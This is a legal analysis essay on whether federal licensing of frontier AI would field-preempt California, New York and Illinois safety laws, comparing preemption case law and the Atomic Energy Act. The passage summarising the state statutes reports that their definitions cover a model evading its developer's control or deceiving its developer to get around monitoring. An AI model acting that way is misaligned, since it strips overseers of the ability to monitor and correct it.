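# Whether federal licensing of frontier AI would displace state safety laws as nuclear licensing did

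## The question, the three kinds of preemption, and the state laws at stake

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law supreme over state law and binds state judges to follow it. Both federal and state rules govern most subjects in American life, and courts use preemption doctrine to decide which state rules survive when Congress legislates on a subject that states already regulate.

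A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Legislators usually define these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, typically with a threshold of 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a state catastrophic-risk law, meaning a statute that requires frontier developers to prevent or disclose risks of mass casualties or very large damage. As of early December 2026, no federal law requiring a license for frontier models appears to be in force, but several federal proposals since 2023 have included a licensing agency, whose permission a developer would need before training or releasing a model.

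Nuclear power is the precedent that makes people doubt state laws would survive if Congress created that agency and wrote nothing about the states. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Congress amended it in 1959, as leaving the states no power over nuclear safety, although the Act contains no general clause to that effect. If courts read an AI licensing statute the same way, the safety laws of all three states would probably be preempted, including any parts that matched the federal rules exactly. If they didn't, a developer with a federal license would still have to file reports and publish safety plans under three states' laws.

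Preempting the three state laws would have effects well beyond those states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), called the laws a de facto national compliance standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate them in those states and everywhere else. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to work out how one compliance program can serve all three states, which suggests that the present burden is manageable. But rules with national reach also look like a matter for the federal government. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, offers the rule of thumb that the states' case is strongest on local matters of health, safety and welfare (the "police power"), while the federal case is strongest on interstate commerce and national security. Frontier AI safety plainly involves both sets of concerns. Bullock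 thinks the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating, but that the broad preemption measures Congress had considered by late 2025 would have done more harm than good.

### Express, conflict and field preemption

A hypothetical state rule, called the pathogen-test rule here, helps distinguish the three kinds of preemption. Before releasing a frontier model in the state, a developer must get an outside laboratory to test whether the model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and must file the results with the state health department.

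Preemption is *express* when Congress writes it into the statute. If the licensing act said that no state may enforce a law regulating the testing of frontier models, the pathogen-test rule would be unenforceable, and lawyers would argue only about the clause's scope. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 has a clause of this type, which displaced state laws relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services". As Bullock recounts, it did not displace state laws on airport zoning or on liability for damaged luggage.

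A House discussion draft of 2026 would bar state laws that specifically regulate the "development" of an AI model but spare laws about what happens after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that many state laws don't clearly separate development from deployment. Under the pathogen-test rule, for example, the developer runs the test before release, but the worry is about what users will do afterwards.

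*Conflict* preemption does not require a preemption clause. A court applies it when nobody can obey both the state rule and federal law, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Suppose the federal agency, to prevent leaks, forbids developers to show pathogen test results to anyone but itself. A developer could not obey that order and also file the results with the state, so federal law would preempt the filing duty. Conflict preemption normally displaces only the state requirements that conflict with federal law. The duty to run the test may well survive, because a developer can run it without disclosing the results to the state.

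Obstruction is a looser idea. If the federal act promised a licensing decision within 60 days and the state's laboratories needed six months, a developer could satisfy both governments by waiting. A court might still hold that the state delay defeats the federal timetable, depending largely on how the judge describes Congress's purpose. A judge who thinks Congress wanted to get American models to market quickly will see the state law as an obstacle, while one who thinks it wanted to prevent catastrophes may see the law as helping.

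*Field* preemption also needs no clause, and it is the kind at issue in the nuclear comparison. Bullock describes it as the doctrine under which courts treat a federal scheme as so pervasive that it occupies an entire field and impliedly displaces any state regulation there. If the act required a license for every frontier model, gave the agency power over all testing standards, and did not mention the states, a court might conclude that Congress meant only the federal government to regulate frontier-model safety. The pathogen-test rule would then be preempted whether or not it conflicted with federal law.

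The subject that Congress has taken over in this way is called the occupied field, and state laws that fall within it are preempted. The field is often narrower than the word suggests. Bullock notes that courts rarely if ever define a field broadly enough to cover every state regulation touching an important technology, and that many state laws on nuclear power plants survived the Atomic Energy Act. Courts also often apply a presumption against preemption, which means they assume Congress does not displace traditional state powers unless that purpose is clear. The tests courts use to decide whether a field exists at all have a long history that began with grain warehouses.

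### Why a perfect copy falls only with the field

Suppose the state then rewrites its rule to copy the federal one word for word, with the same test, laboratories and deadline.

Conflict preemption will usually leave in place a state rule that copies a federal testing requirement, because a developer can comply with both by running the test once and sending the results to both governments. Whether an express preemption clause displaces the copy depends on the clause's wording. The federal medical device statute, which Bullock quotes, bars state requirements that are "different from" the federal ones, so it doesn't bar a copy. A broader clause barring all state laws on frontier-model testing would displace the copy too. Without an express clause, only field preemption displaces a state rule that fully agrees with federal law.

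Field preemption determines who may regulate, whatever the content of the rule, so it bars even a state rule that copies the federal one. The developer's duties would be the same under both, but the copy would add a second enforcer. The state attorney general could sue over a lapse for which the federal agency had decided a warning was enough. State judges could interpret the same words differently from federal judges. If the federal agency later dropped the pathogen test as useless, the state's copy would stay in force until the legislature repealed it. A Congress that wanted a single regulator would have reason to object to all of this.

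A federal *floor* lets states set stricter rules, so if the agency requires one pathogen test, a state may require two. A federal *ceiling* forbids stricter state rules but, unlike an occupied field, allows state rules that are no stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a frontier AI bill to preempt only less stringent state laws, which would make it a floor.

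Clauses like that reduce how much courts must infer but don't always eliminate inference, since a court can still ask what Congress implied about state laws the clause doesn't cover. A statute without any such clause is the clearest test of the nuclear comparison.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three statutes are similar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act was more distinctive at first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum in which she complained that the text lacked "adequate specificity", and in 2026 she signed a replacement that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls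 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. It lists no House amendment, so the version the Senate passed very probably became law.

The terms below come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* and the Senate version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

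| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if the model has a presence in New York | Same as California |
| Large frontier developer | Also has annual revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
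| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, large developers |
| Disclosure statement on file with the state | None | Large developers; renewal every two years | Large developers; yearly renewal |
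| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

So in early December 2026 only California's law is in effect. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) shows the law's penalty section as the legislature enacted it.

All three legislatures define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control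 of its developer or user.

The central requirement in each state is that large developers publish a safety framework describing how they identify and respond to dangerous capabilities, secure their model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and handle risks from using the model inside the company. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

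None of the three legislatures set a level of safety that models must meet. Each developer writes its own standard, and the state can penalize it for breaking that standard. If a court found that federal law occupied the field, it would therefore have to decide whether a law of this sort regulates safety or only requires a company to disclose its safety practices and follow them.

The reporting deadlines differ more than the table suggests, because they start running at different moments. In California, the 15 days run from the developer's discovery of a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. Pozza, Scott and White call the New York deadline a marked departure from California's. A "critical safety incident" is in most cases a serious failure that has already happened,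 such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception, which counts even if nobody is hurt, is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside audits. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor gets unredacted access to whatever it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance with the Act's framework and transparency duties, including whether the developer has followed its own framework, so it does not determine whether a model is safe.

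California has since enacted two laws on AI auditors, both of which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from January 1, 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to buy an audit, and an executive order of September 18 makes some of the deadlines about a year earlier.

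None of the three states requires a license. New York and Illinois come closest because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact people. Neither legislature gave its agency power to reject a complete filing because the model looks dangerous, so the requirement is a form of registration. A federal license would therefore be a new kind of control, and no state licensing requirement would conflict with it.

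### How the state laws provide for a federal one

The drafters in all three states expected that federal rules might come. Under one section of SB 53, the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This adds little to the Supremacy Clause. In California and New York, state officials may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements, and the state will treat it as complying with the state reporting duty, though New York still requires a copy of each report.

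Under Illinois's broader version, a developer that follows the designated federal rules counts as complying with the whole Act, provided those rules also include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones.

These provisions would make compliance easier under a federal floor, or under a federal law that left state rules alone. They would not protect the state laws from field preemption, and might even show why those laws are vulnerable to it. In all three states, a developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it has violated state law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. The state would then be enforcing its own copy of a federal rule, which would probably survive a claim of conflict preemption but would be preempted if federal law occupied the field.

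### The executive order of December 11, 2025

President Trump has already tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also called for a legislative proposal for a national framework that would preempt them.

The order cannot occupy a field, because courts base a finding of field preemption on what Congress did in a statute. An executive order instructs federal officials and can displace state law only where Congress has delegated that power. Agency regulations can likewise preempt state rules only within the authority a statute gives them. Congress has enacted no frontier AI statute that gives the president or an agency this authority. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The order's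 own call for legislation is consistent with this reading, since a president who could displace state laws alone would not need a bill.

A lawsuit by the task force would need some other legal basis. The government could argue that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. A win would invalidate all or part of that law but leave other states free to legislate on the same subject. The status of any suits under the order is unconfirmed as of early December 2026. The order has not stopped states from legislating. Hochul's replacement text, Pritzker's signature on SB 315 and California's two auditing laws all came after it.

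## How courts infer an occupied field: from grain warehouses to tax forms

The modern tests for an occupied field come from a dispute over a federal license. In 1944 Rice, a partnership that owned and shipped grain, complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission about the warehouses that stored its grain. Rice accused them of charging excessive rates, favoring the federal government over other customers, mixing good public grain with their own inferior grain, keeping unsafe elevators and operating without an Illinois license. The Secretary of Agriculture had licensed the warehouses under the United States Warehouse Act, and they sued to stop the state proceeding, arguing that federal law had displaced Illinois's rules. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted most of that argument.

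### A license that became exclusive

The Warehouse Act deferred to state law when Congress passed it in 1916. One section provided that nothing in the Act should limit state laws on warehouses. Another required each licensee to post a bond securing its obligations under state as well as federal law. In 1931 Congress deleted both provisions and made the Secretary's "power, jurisdiction, and authority" exclusive over federal licensees for as long as their licenses lasted. A Senate committee explained that the Act's dependence on state law had made federal warehouse receipts less valuable as collateral.

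Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the majority, asked whether the federal Act regulated the matter behind each of Rice's charges in any way. It regulated nine of them, and Illinois lost its power over all nine: rates, discrimination between customers, warehouses dealing in grain while storing the public's, the mixing of grades, rebates on storage charges, unsafe buildings, the state license, abandonment of service, and the filing of rate schedules. The Act did not regulate three others, so Illinois could still insist on approving a warehouse's contracts with its affiliates, its contracts and leases with other utilities, and its issues of long-term securities. Douglas recognized that a state veto over securities might one day stop a warehouse from building an addition that the Secretary required, but he left that conflict for a later case.

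The federal rules were often much weaker than the state rules they displaced. Illinois could fix storage rates, while the Secretary could only suspend or revoke the license of a warehouse whose rates were unreasonable. Illinois wanted to stop public warehouses from storing and dealing in their own grain, but federal law mainly required them to disclose it. Douglas held that the federal scheme prevailed even where it was "more modest" than the state's. By the same reasoning, a frontier AI statute that occupied the field could replace Illinois's yearly audit with nothing stronger than a disclosure duty.

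But the result depended on the 1931 wording. Illinois argued that state rules stood unless they actually conflicted with federal ones, and Douglas conceded that this reading had "great plausibility". He added that the case for leaving state rules alone would have been strong if Congress had done no more than delete the language subordinating the Act to state law. He decided otherwise because of the word "exclusive", the change to the bond, and the committee's assurance that licensees could operate "without regard to State acts". Lawyers cite the opinion for inferring an occupied field when Congress hasn't addressed the question, but Congress had addressed it in this statute. An AI licensing act with no comparable sentence would lack the evidence that decided the case.

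Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by Justice Wiley Rutledge, thought even that evidence was too weak. His dissent pointed out that no warehouse needed a federal license, so Congress was content to have neighboring warehouses operate under different rules. Forty states had warehouse laws by 1931. Frankfurter also cited the program's appropriations, which rose from $241,000 for 1931 to $312,200 for 1932 but fell back to $271,383 for 1935. They would probably have grown more if the Secretary had taken over from forty states. The Secretary's reports also did not list freedom from state rules among the advantages of a license. Frankfurter concluded that the majority had created uniform "non-regulation" by removing state powers that no federal official could exercise. A thinly staffed AI agency could leave a similar gap. The majority reasoned that Congress may choose to take all regulatory authority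 for itself, and nothing in its opinion makes that choice depend on how much the federal government then regulates.

### Three signs of a field, and a companion case

Before applying the Warehouse Act, Douglas set out an approach that courts still quote. He said the presumption against preemption gives way only to the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress", and he listed ways a court might find that purpose. The federal scheme may be so pervasive that a court can reasonably infer Congress left no room for states to supplement it. The federal interest may be so dominant that courts assume federal law excludes state law. The object of the federal statute and the character of the obligations it imposes may also reveal that purpose. Douglas also mentioned state policies that produce results inconsistent with a federal objective, which lawyers now treat as conflict preemption.

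These tests are hard to apply. Douglas did not say how many federal rules make a scheme pervasive, and he called the underlying question "perplexing". His decision in a second case that day shows that thorough regulation was not enough to displace state law.

Rice's complaint had also named the Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange whose rules determined which warehouses' receipts traders could use to settle futures contracts. The Board also needed federal permission, and the Secretary, who had designated it a "contract market" under the Commodity Exchange Act, could suspend or revoke that status for violations. In *Rice v. Board of Trade of City of Chicago* (1947), Douglas called the Act a comprehensive regulation of futures trading and described its reporting duties, investigations, criminal penalties and broad rulemaking powers. Yet he found no occupied field, because Congress had not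 declared the federal system exclusive. Illinois could regulate the exchange except where state rules conflicted with federal ones. The official syllabus adds that nobody could know whether they would conflict until the state had adopted some.

The two decisions come close to a controlled comparison. Both arose from the same complaint, Douglas wrote both opinions, they were issued on the same day, and both involved a federal official who could withdraw permission to operate. The main difference Douglas identified was that only the warehouse law declared federal authority exclusive. He also noted that Congress had treated the Board's own rules differently from the Secretary's and had attached no civil or criminal sanctions to them. This matters for AI because California, New York and Illinois all let developers write their own safety frameworks. If Congress copied that approach, a federal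 agency might license developers while leaving the content of the safety rules largely to them. A state could then argue that its AI law was closer to the regulation Illinois could still impose on the exchange than to the regulation it could no longer impose on the warehouses.

### Alien registration and the state copy

Douglas relied on *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941) for the idea of a dominant federal interest. Pennsylvania had required adult noncitizens to register every year, pay a dollar, carry an identity card and show it to the police on demand. During litigation over that law, Congress passed the Alien Registration Act of 1940. The federal Act required noncitizens aged 14 and over to register once and give fingerprints. It kept their files confidential and did not make them carry a card.

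Justice Hugo Black, writing for six Justices, held that Pennsylvania could not enforce its law. He stressed that one state's mistreatment of foreigners can provoke a dispute with another country that harms the whole nation. He also noted that Congress had tried to protect law-abiding noncitizens from intrusive police surveillance, which an identity card would invite. Once Congress had enacted a complete scheme on such a subject, he reasoned, states could not interfere with it or add to it. Three Justices dissented, arguing that both laws could stand because Pennsylvania's did not stop anyone from complying with the federal one.

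Black's opinion mixes two kinds of preemption. His language about a complete scheme supports field preemption, but he also described Pennsylvania's law as an obstacle to Congress's purposes. Courts have since used that phrase as the standard formula for conflict preemption. The distinction mattered in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), where the Court treated four provisions of SB 1070, an Arizona immigration law, differently from one another.

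The Court struck down only one provision on field preemption grounds. Arizona had made it a state crime for noncitizens to break the federal rules on completing and carrying registration documents. Congress had by then added a duty to carry them, so Arizona could claim to be enforcing the federal standard. But Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Congress had occupied the field of alien registration, which ruled out even state laws that paralleled federal ones. Otherwise, Arizona could bring charges where federal officials had decided that a prosecution would harm federal policy. Arizona had also excluded probation as a punishment, although federal law allowed it. Six of the eight participating Justices agreed that this provision was invalid.

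The other three turned on whether state law conflicted with federal law:

- Arizona could not make it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to seek or do work. Congress had chosen to penalize employers instead, and Kennedy concluded that the state penalty obstructed that choice.
- Arizona could not let its officers arrest people without a warrant because they appeared to be deportable. That would have given state officers more power than Congress had given trained federal ones.
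- Arizona could, at least for the time being, require officers to check the immigration status of people they had lawfully stopped. The Court thought it too early to assume that state courts would apply the rule in a way that conflicted with federal law.

A court can find an occupied field within a large federal statute without extending it to everything the statute covers. Congress regulated immigration in great detail, but the Court identified alien registration as the occupied field. Under that holding, a state could not protect its frontier AI law by copying the federal standard if frontier safety were a field of that kind, which would still have to be shown. The comparison with *Hines* would be easier if the federal agency were created mainly to protect national security, since its decisions might affect foreign governments, whereas an agency created to prevent industrial accidents would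 look more like part of the ordinary safety regulation that states have long shared.

### Tax forms and the edge of the field

*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) shows that the outcome of a preemption case can depend heavily on how the field is described. Employers must use a federal form, the I-9, to check that a new employee may legally work in the United States. Congress limited the use of the form and the information in it to a list of federal purposes. Three noncitizens without permission to work had given Kansas employers other people's Social Security numbers on their I-9s and their income-tax withholding forms. Kansas relied on the tax forms to prosecute them under its general laws on identity theft and false information.

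The Kansas Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the false numbers also appeared on the I-9s. All nine Justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that no federal clause expressly preempted the prosecutions, but they split 5–4 on implied preemption.

The defendants argued that Congress had occupied the field of fraud on the federal system for verifying work authorization. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, answered that tax withholding lay outside that field. Both citizens and noncitizens complete the withholding forms, which exist to collect taxes, and employers do not use them to decide whether someone may work. He wrote that Congress rarely legislates so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, and found that it had not done so here. He also rejected the argument that state prosecutions would upset federal enforcement priorities, because under the Supremacy Clause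 state law yields to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, defined the field by the defendants' purpose. In his view, Congress had reserved to the federal government the policing of fraud committed to show that a person may work. The defendants had filled in all the forms as part of getting a job, and the false numbers had to match across them. Letting Kansas prosecute the tax forms would therefore let it police that same fraud.

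Both sides in *Garcia* accepted that field preemption exists. Alito defined the field by a verification procedure, while Breyer defined it by the defendants' purpose in completing several documents at once. The same choice would arise over a state law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents. A state could present the law as a public-safety reporting rule, useful to emergency officials whether or not the federal government licenses the model. The developer could answer that the reports exist to check whether the model was safe to release, which the federal agency had decided. *Garcia* helps the state only if its law has a function distinct from licensing, just as the tax forms plainly had a function distinct from verification.

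### Preemption needs a federal rule for private parties

Another limit comes from *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A federal statute prohibited states from authorizing sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. Supporters of the statute argued that it merely preempted state law. Alito, again writing for the Court, held that a preemption provision is valid only if Congress is using a power the Constitution gives it and courts can read the provision as regulating private actors. The betting statute failed the second condition because it gave orders to state legislatures without giving private parties any federal right or duty.

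A clause phrased as a command to states can still give private parties rights. Alito read the airline deregulation statute, which is phrased that way, as giving airlines a right to set their rates and routes free of state control. He explained field preemption in the same way. Federal registration law imposed duties on noncitizens and, as the Court had read it in *Arizona*, gave them a right to be free of any other registration requirements.

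A frontier AI license would almost certainly satisfy *Murphy*, because it would set requirements that developers must meet before training or releasing a model. It would be harder to show that the license also gives them a right to be free of additional state duties, since a permit can mean that its holder has met one government's conditions while leaving other governments free to set their own. By contrast, a federal ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules for developers, would at least be open to challenge under *Murphy*. Congress would be safer phrasing the ban as a right of developers to operate free of the specified state rules.

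### When the presumption helps the states

The presumption against preemption matters most when the other evidence is balanced. In the warehouse case it applied because Illinois had regulated grain storage for about seventy years, but the 1931 amendment overcame it. The Supreme Court declined to apply it to state rules for oil tankers in *United States v. Locke* (2000) because of the long federal role in maritime commerce. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court held that courts interpreting an express preemption clause should look to its plain wording without any presumption.

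Whether state AI laws would benefit from the presumption against preemption depends on how broadly a judge describes the states' regulatory tradition. States have protected residents from dangerous products and workplaces since the nineteenth century, and a judge could treat SB 53 as a new example. If the judge instead describes the tradition as supervising general-purpose models that companies sell nationally, it began with SB 53. The broader description seems better, because under the narrower one every new technology would start outside the states' traditional powers. But a court might give the broader description less weight if Congress presented the license as a national security measure.

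### The textualist objection

Some Justices object to inferring preemption from Congress's purposes. Justice Clarence Thomas set out the argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) and repeated it in *Garcia*, where Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him. The Supremacy Clause makes "Laws" supreme, and a purpose that never passed both houses of Congress is not a law. Statutes are also compromises, so a judge who strikes down state laws that seem to hinder a statute's main aim may give one side a victory it failed to win in Congress. Thomas directs this argument chiefly at obstacle preemption, but it also weakens any finding of an occupied field that rests on little more than a judge's view of what Congress would have wanted.

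Gorsuch developed the point in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), which left in place a state ban on uranium mining. He wrote that a "brooding federal interest" is not enough to preempt state law, and that a litigant must point to a constitutional provision or a statute that does so. Only Thomas and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined his opinion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed with the result but thought Gorsuch had gone further than the case required, so his reasoning isn't binding.

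One reply is that the structure of a statute is part of its text. If Congress enacts a complete set of permissions, duties, exceptions and penalties, a reader can infer that it meant the set to be complete. Courts have also said since 1947 that they will draw this inference, so Congress may have relied on it when deciding what to leave unsaid. This reply has some force for a statute like the Warehouse Act. It has less for a bill that only creates an agency and tells it to make models safe, because that bill contains no detailed rules from which a court could infer completeness. The argument about reliance is also weakened by the fact that Congress could write an express preemption clause instead.

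The textualist argument does not always favor the states. Thomas has also argued that courts should not strain to reconcile state law with federal law, because the Supremacy Clause ends by making federal law binding despite anything "to the Contrary" in state law. On that view, the presumption against preemption loses much of its support. Courts would apply clear federal text over state law and uphold state law where no federal text displaces it.

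### Preemption rulings of 2026

Two of the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 preemption decisions help predict how it would treat an AI license. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* arose from a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier severely injured in the bombing, sued the military contractor Fluor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the bomber, who worked for a Fluor subcontractor. A federal appeals court held that federal law preempted his suit because applying state tort law to a contractor in combat created a conflict, whatever the state duty required.

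This was close to a field argument, since it would have barred state suits even against a contractor that had disobeyed the military. Thomas, writing for six Justices, rejected it because no statute or constitutional provision displaced the claims, and Fluor could have obeyed both its military instructions and state law. He added that even in areas of "uniquely federal interest", the Court's precedents require a significant conflict with state law. Alito, joined in dissent by Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh, argued that preemption is not limited to express preemption and impossibility, and that the Constitution's assignment of war powers excludes state law from combat operations. He traced implied preemption back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which Chief Justice John Marshall barred a state tax on a federal bank although no federal law expressly did so.

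*Hencely* makes it harder to infer an occupied field from federal importance alone. The majority would not exclude state tort law from a military base in a war zone without a statute or a significant conflict, so a developer would struggle to exclude state AI laws just by showing that AI matters to national security. But the decision did not overrule *Hines* or the warehouse decision, and a future AI licensing law would supply the statute that Fluor lacked.

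The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), concerned a product that needs federal approval. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because the label on the weedkiller Roundup carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had repeatedly approved that label, and Congress had barred states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for seven Justices, held that the agency's approval was itself a federal requirement, so the statute expressly preempted Durnell's claim. The Court did not consider Monsanto's separate argument for implied preemption.

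The federal pesticide law shows that federal approval does not have to exempt a product from all state law. As Kavanaugh noted, a state may still regulate the sale and use of a federally registered pesticide, and could even ban it. Congress made the label uniform but let both the EPA and the states decide whether to allow the product. An AI statute could divide authority similarly, for instance by making federal safety tests the only permissible tests while letting states restrict where a model may operate.

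Thomas joined the majority but questioned how far agency decisions can preempt state law, since the "Laws" in the Supremacy Clause are those that Congress and the president make. No other Justice joined his opinion, but it would matter for an AI agency because Congress would probably leave most safety standards to regulations and individual licensing decisions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Gorsuch, argued that Missouri's duty to warn matched the federal ban on labels without adequate warnings, so the federal preemption clause did not displace it.

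On the day the Court decided *Hencely*, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, placed Thomas and Gorsuch on one side of a divide among the conservative Justices, with Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh favoring broader preemption. The votes don't fit that divide neatly. Kavanaugh joined Gorsuch's opinion in the uranium case, Alito wrote the decision refusing to find an occupied field in *Garcia*, and Thomas and Gorsuch disagreed over Roundup. A safer reading is that litigants win preemption more easily when they can point to words in a statute. Neither *Hencely* nor *Durnell* ended field preemption, but both offer little help to a developer whose case rests on a statute's silence.

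### Five field indicators

The precedents suggest five questions, called the field indicators here, for comparing licensing statutes. They adapt the courts' reasoning to licensing and are not an official legal test.

| Field indicator | Favors an occupied field | Favors shared power |
|---|---|---|
| How broad is the license requirement? | Everyone in the activity must have federal permission | The license is optional or covers only some participants |
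| Who sets the safety standards? | Congress or the agency sets them and can enforce them | Companies write their own, or the agency only collects information |
| What does the text provide about the states? | Congress makes federal authority exclusive | Congress preserves state law, or leaves the matter open |
| How strong is the federal interest? | State action could disrupt foreign relations or defense | The subject is one of ordinary health and safety |
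| How is the field's edge drawn? | The state law regulates the very matter that the license covers | The state law has a separate function, as tax forms did in Kansas |

Statutory text about the states carries more weight than the other indicators, so a statute's score is not a simple count. Such text overcame weak evidence of breadth in the warehouse case, where the license was voluntary, and its absence outweighed comprehensive regulation in the futures case. Breadth and federal standards matter more when Congress has written nothing about the states, because a court then has to infer exclusivity from the regulatory scheme. After *Hencely*, a strong federal interest can probably support that inference but is a poor substitute for it.

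Once a court finds that Congress has occupied a field, the field's boundary determines which state laws are preempted. Suppose Congress licensed the release of frontier models and a court found that it had occupied the field of pre-release safety. The hypothetical pathogen-test rule would be preempted because it sets a condition for release. A duty to report a dangerous failure six months after release might survive, as might a state's rules for its own purchases of AI systems. If the court instead read the same statute as occupying the field of frontier-model safety in general, the reporting duty would probably be preempted too.

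## Nuclear power: why the Atomic Energy Act left states no room on safety

Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a federal license, whereas a grain warehouse could operate without one. The federal government also owned nuclear technology before any company did, a very different history from that of frontier AI. Courts concluded partly because of these two facts that Congress had taken reactor safety away from the states.

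### From federal monopoly to federal license

Enrico Fermi demonstrated the first reactor in 1942, and Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, when nuclear energy was used mainly for military purposes. Chief Judge Matthes recounted this history in the Eighth Circuit's *Northern States Power Company v. The State of Minnesota* (1971), the leading decision on state limits for reactors. The 1946 Act gave the federal government a monopoly over fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. A new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), owned the material and the plants that produced it. State safety rules were not yet an issue because states had no private nuclear industry to regulate.

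By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, so the Atomic Energy Act of that year let them own and run reactors under a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). They had to lease enriched fuel from the government until 1964, when Congress let licensees own it. Anyone acquiring, transferring, possessing or using nuclear materials also needed the AEC's permission, as Justice Harry Blackmun explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990). Section 271 of the 1954 Act preserved state authority over the generation, sale and transmission of electricity, but Congress wrote no comparable provision for safety.

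Section 274, which Congress added in 1959 to "clarify the respective responsibilities" of the states and the AEC, is the closest the Act comes to a rule on state safety powers. Three of its subsections later mattered in court:

- Subsection (b) let the AEC hand a state the regulation of radiation hazards from certain nuclear materials, in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. The state's governor had to sign an agreement, and Congress provided that the state "shall have authority" over those materials while the agreement lasted.
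- Subsection (c) listed powers that the AEC had to keep. They included the construction and operation of reactors, and the disposal of materials that the AEC judged too hazardous to leave to the states.
- Subsection (k) provided that nothing in the section affected state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

Most states have since signed agreements under subsection (b) and are known as agreement states.

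The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the House and Senate members who handled the bill, explained why the bill treated reactors differently from smaller sources. Hospitals and factories across the country used radioisotopes (radioactive forms of ordinary elements), the danger from each source was local and limited, and states already regulated similar hazards such as X-ray machines. The committee considered reactors dangerous enough to keep under the AEC.

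The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Public concern about safety grew after a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) links that concern to Congress's decision to create an independent regulator. A 1974 statute abolished the AEC and transferred its licensing powers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975. Courts have treated the NRC as inheriting the AEC's exclusive authority over safety.

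### What a reactor license controls

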